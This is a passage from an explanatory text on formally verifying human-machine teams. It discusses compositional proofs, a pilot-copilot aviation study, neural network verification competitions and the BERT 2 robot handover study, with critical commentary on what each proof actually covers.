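Abstraction makes the model smaller by merging states whose differences do not matter for the property. If the question is only whether a pump can run with unconfirmed settings, 30 states per pump and interface might be enough. The combined model of the nurse and three pumps then has at most 540,000 states. A safety proof carries over to the real pumps as long as the small model allows everything they can do. However, the checker cannot find a fault in anything the analyst has left out.

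Compositional proof verifies each part of a system separately. The analyst gives each part a contract stating what the part guarantees and what it assumes about the others. For three pumps, this means checking three models of up to 108,000 states each instead of one with 3.1 trillion. A further proof shows that the contracts together imply the property of the whole system.

Verifying each pump separately can miss conflicting demands on the nurse who attends them. Each pump's contract may assume that the nurse responds to its alarm within a minute, which is reasonable for one pump but not for three that sound at once. All three proofs are correct, but the nurse cannot satisfy their assumptions at the same time. To detect this conflict, the analyst needs a model of the nurse's attention that includes all three alarms.

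### A pilot, a software copilot and three sensors

In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) applied compositional proof to urban air mobility, meaning short passenger flights in and around cities. Two NASA researchers advised them on the two scenarios. In one, tall buildings make the GPS unreliable. A software copilot detects that the GPS position differs from those of two other sensors and alerts the pilot, who decides whether to accept the copilot's assessment. In the other, the pilot sees a damaged vehicle on the landing pad and calls off the landing, and the copilot suggests other places to land.

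The proof has two levels. At the upper level, the model contains contracts for the pilot and the copilot, from which the researchers used a tool called AGREE to prove nine properties of the team. One is that the system keeps using its current sensor if the pilot disagrees that the sensor is unreliable. At the lower level, the researchers translated the copilot's rules into the input language of the model checker nuXmv and ran 50 queries, 24 for the sensor scenario and 26 for the landing.

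They combined this with a flight simulator in which a human pilot could fly the scenarios with the copilot in an AW609 aircraft. The simulator also supplied facts for the model checker, such as how the throttle affects altitude. Without these facts, the checker produced impossible counterexamples, including an aircraft that stayed at altitude zero on full throttle.

Some of the nine properties establish very little. The property that the pilot responds to alerts only restates the pilot's contract, under which the pilot answers every alert exactly one step later. Three others together rule out having only one reliable sensor, but this follows from the definition, which counts a sensor as reliable if its position is close to that of at least one other sensor. Two sensors with the same error would therefore count as reliable, and a correct third would not. The position alarm on the Royal Majesty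 failed for the same reason.

Under a more informative property, an unreliable sensor can remain in use only if the pilot disagreed with the copilot, the sensor has just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor was available one step earlier.

The contracts are only loosely linked to the copilot's code. They mention a recommended sensor, which the code does not represent, so the researchers had to check the nearest equivalent. One formula requires that the copilot select no new sensor until a sensor is faulty and the pilot agrees. "Until" requires its second condition to come true, so a proof of the formula implies that the pilot eventually agrees in every run of the model. The proof therefore does not cover a pilot who keeps disagreeing. The formula also does not restrict what the copilot does after the first agreement.

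The exercise was better at finding mistakes. It exposed five errors in the copilot's design, two in the translation, one in the copilot's requirements and one in the pilot's. For example, the copilot recommended switching to another sensor without checking that the new one was reliable. One translation error gave a variable the wrong type, which made false properties provable. The researchers noticed this error because the proofs finished immediately.

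Bhattacharyya and colleagues leave for future work the case of a busy pilot who answers late or not at all. For a real aircraft, that case probably matters more than most of the nine properties.

### What a proof about a neural network covers

Continuous motion also causes a state explosion, as the reachability grids for vehicles showed. A grid cannot come close to handling a neural network that processes camera images, because even a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs.

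Verification tools calculate with ranges of values. For example, a tiny network might take as input x, a car's offset from the center of its lane, between −1 and 1 meter. One neuron computes max(0, x), another computes max(0, −x), and the output is their sum, which should equal the car's distance from the center. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds 1.5.

Each neuron's result lies between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2, which is too wide a range to prove the property. The tool therefore splits the input range at zero. If x is negative or zero, the first neuron gives 0 and the second at most 1, so the output is at most 1. If x is positive, the same is true with the neurons exchanged, so two short calculations cover infinitely many inputs.

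A larger network may require splits on many neurons. Thirty splits can produce more than a billion cases, so the tools try to compute ranges tight enough to make most splits unnecessary.

An annual competition compares these tools. Each task consists of a network, conditions on its inputs and outputs, and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight participating teams, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports eleven teams with 13 tools. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer, so giving no answer is better than guessing. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines refined ranges with splitting and can handle several kinds of network, including transformers.

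The competition also adopted a more expressive specification language in 2026. The previous language could not describe properties that involve several networks or repeated use of the same network. Specifications for a controller need to describe repeated use, because each steering command changes the network's next input. To prove that a car stays in its lane, the analyst has to verify the network together with a model of the car. Farrell and colleagues mention a separate competition category for such control loops. They also describe an underwater vehicle whose developers verified the networks that interpret its sonar images, as well as some aspects of the complete control loop.

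Rounding is another difficulty, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic but computers run networks with rounded numbers. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the specification only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample can overturn a proof only if it satisfies the original conditions without any tolerance. Ladner and colleagues note that the verdict on a borderline case can still depend on the software that runs the network.

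The hardest part is specifying what the network should do. An analyst can specify all images that differ only slightly from a given photograph of a pedestrian, but nobody can specify all images that show a pedestrian. The proofs therefore cover inputs close to known examples, or networks whose inputs are a few measured quantities. Farrell and colleagues see a need for new specification languages for perception. Formal methods are even further from handling language-model agents that can take on almost any task.

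Pedestrians in images are much harder to define formally than distance and speed. For now, the best solution is usually to add a verified fallback controller, as in the Simplex architecture, and specify its behavior in terms of distance and speed. The fallback needs its own sensor, because it offers little protection if its distance measurements come from the same network that interprets the images.

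### Three answers about one robot

A proof can also be correct for a model that misrepresents the person or the robot. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) tested for this in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* by studying one task in three ways. In the task, the humanoid robot BERT 2 picks up an object, such as a table leg, and holds it out to a person. It should let go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling gently.

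The researchers built a probabilistic model for the model checker PRISM and a physical simulation that ran the robot's actual code. They also tested the handover with ten volunteers, who each received the object ten times. The three methods initially gave different success rates for the handover.

| Evidence, in order | Successful handovers |
|---|---|
| Model checking, original model | 99.9995% |
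| Simulation, original version | 80 of 100 |
| Trials with people | 88 of 100 |
| Simulation, adjusted after the trials | 439 of 500 (87.8%) |
| Model checking, adjusted after the trials | 88.0% |

The original simulation overestimated how often the robot drops the object, at about 20 percent of attempts, whereas the real robot dropped it in 3 of 100 separate tests. The original PRISM model did not include dropping.

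PRISM's estimate was too high mainly because the model assumed that sensor errors were independent. It gave each of the three sensors a 95 percent chance of a correct reading and let the robot keep trying until it ran out of time. The chance that at least one sensor is wrong is about 14 percent for a single attempt, but less than 1 in 100,000 for six attempts in a row. The real errors were not independent, because some volunteers pulled too gently for the robot to notice, and another reading does not help if the person keeps pulling just as gently.

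Entering the error rates from the trials barely changed the result. The estimate fell to 90 percent only when the researchers allowed each sensor a single verdict per handover. They then added the chance of dropping the object, and that of a software crash which had appeared in the simulation:

(1 − 0.071) × (1 − 0.031) × (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.002) ≈ 0.88

The factors stand for the pressure sensor, the location sensor, the grip and the crash. The more accurate model had 15,623 states instead of 42,960, so making a model more realistic does not always worsen state explosion.

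Webster and colleagues report an average of 87.9 percent, plus or minus 0.1, for the three final results. That margin measures only how closely the three methods agree, and they agree partly because the researchers used the trials to adjust the other two. If the trials are independent, the true success rate for such volunteers could be between about 80 and 93 percent. That range is above the study's requirement for a research robot (60 percent) and below its requirement for a factory robot (95 percent).

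Data from the ten volunteers are not enough to predict how other people would fare. Eight had experience in robotics, all ten practiced until they had succeeded three times in a row, and the researchers had asked them to make the handover work.

The results for other requirements are more worrying. For example, PRISM gave a probability of 1 that the robot would meet the requirement not to let go if the person is not ready. But the modeled person was always ready, and the modeled sensors never reported readiness by mistake, because no such error had occurred in the trials. None could have, since the volunteers were ready every time. The simulation covered the requirement in 53 runs, but it defined "ready" by the robot's own sensor readings, so it could not detect a sensor error either. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the robot might let go when the person is not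 ready and drop a heavy object on their foot.

Another requirement is that the robot start at a restricted speed. It broke this rule in 20 of 98 trials, according to the results table (the text gives 78 failures, but that is the number of passes). The simulation showed the same fault in 63 of 500 runs. PRISM could not have found this fault because the model contains no speeds or distances.

The crash, by contrast, appeared only in the simulation, in 1 of 500 runs. If it is equally common on the real robot, there is an 82 percent chance that it will not occur in 100 trials.

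So each method found something another missed, which is a good reason to use all three. How to combine their results is less clear. Webster and colleagues suggest that if three methods put a system's reliability at 92, 98 and 93 percent, they agree on "92 percent or greater". But this does not follow if all three share a mistaken assumption, such as that people always pay attention. Farrell and colleagues list as an open question whether anyone can calculate an overall level of confidence from different kinds of evidence.

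### Comfort, trust and too much help

Some requirements are hard to write down. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give the example of a rehabilitation robot that must keep a patient upright but should otherwise stay out of the way, because patients benefit from doing the work themselves. If the specification requires only that the patient never fall, a robot that carries the patient's whole weight satisfies it.

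An engineer could add a requirement that the robot carry at most 30 percent of the patient's weight. The two requirements are then unrealizable together, because the patient's legs may give way. The limit has to lapse when the patient starts to fall, so somebody must define when a fall starts. The right limit may also differ between patients, and may change for the same patient within a month. A therapist can set it, but can only learn from the patient's recovery whether it was a good choice.

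Comfort and trust pose a similar problem. A robot has to be safe and also seem safe, which may require it to stay farther from people than physical safety requires. One of the rules for BERT 2 limits the speed of its hand to 250 millimeters per second within 10 centimeters of a person. The robot obeyed this rule in all 90 trials that provided a verdict, but this doesn't show that the volunteers felt at ease. Farrell and colleagues mention an even vaguer requirement, to be polite and let people pass when that is culturally appropriate.

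When a person and a robot share control, the robot also needs to estimate how far it can rely on the person, who may be tired or unable to do the task. A requirement that simply increased people's trust could be harmful, because people can trust a system too much, as the officers of the Royal Majesty did with their GPS.

Engineers usually verify a measurable substitute, such as distance, force or waiting time, and test with people whether it reflects what those people care about. If it does not, they have to change the measure. Another approach is to give people good reasons to trust the system. Farrell and colleagues describe a system that helps to assess emergency patients. Its developers used rules specified by clinicians, so that clinicians can examine the reasoning behind a suggestion. Nobody has yet evaluated it with real patients.

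### When something changes after the proof

Rigidity, the third limit that Haugh and colleagues named in 2018, affects every method in some way. A proof can stop applying even if nobody alters the system, because the surroundings change or people adapt to the machine.

Contracts reduce the work of updating a proof. If a manufacturer updates one of the three infusion pumps, the analyst can recheck only that pump against its contract. But if the new version sounds an extra alarm and requires a response within 30 seconds instead of a minute, the contract's assumption about the nurse has changed. The analyst then has to repeat the proof for the whole team, even though the other pumps haven't changed.

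Machines that learn while in use are harder to verify because they have no fixed version to check. Haugh and colleagues call for regular retesting and for models that predict how learning will change a system's behavior. Engineers can also switch off learning between checks, but the system then adapts more slowly. The Department of Defense proposed keeping a learning system within set limits during operation, as a fallback controller does. The limits stay the same while the learned part changes, so the proof about them remains valid.

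To handle changes in the surroundings, engineers can instead restrict where and under what conditions a system may operate, and prove its properties only for those conditions. Farrell and colleagues observe that most autonomous systems in use today work under such restrictions, many of which they consider sensible. One of their examples is a maintenance robot on a fenced solar farm, whose developers had little need to consider encounters with people. A proof for such a robot may assume that nobody is on the site. That assumption can fail without any change to the robot if a visitor leaves the gate open, so the site needs a sensor on the gate or a person who checks it.
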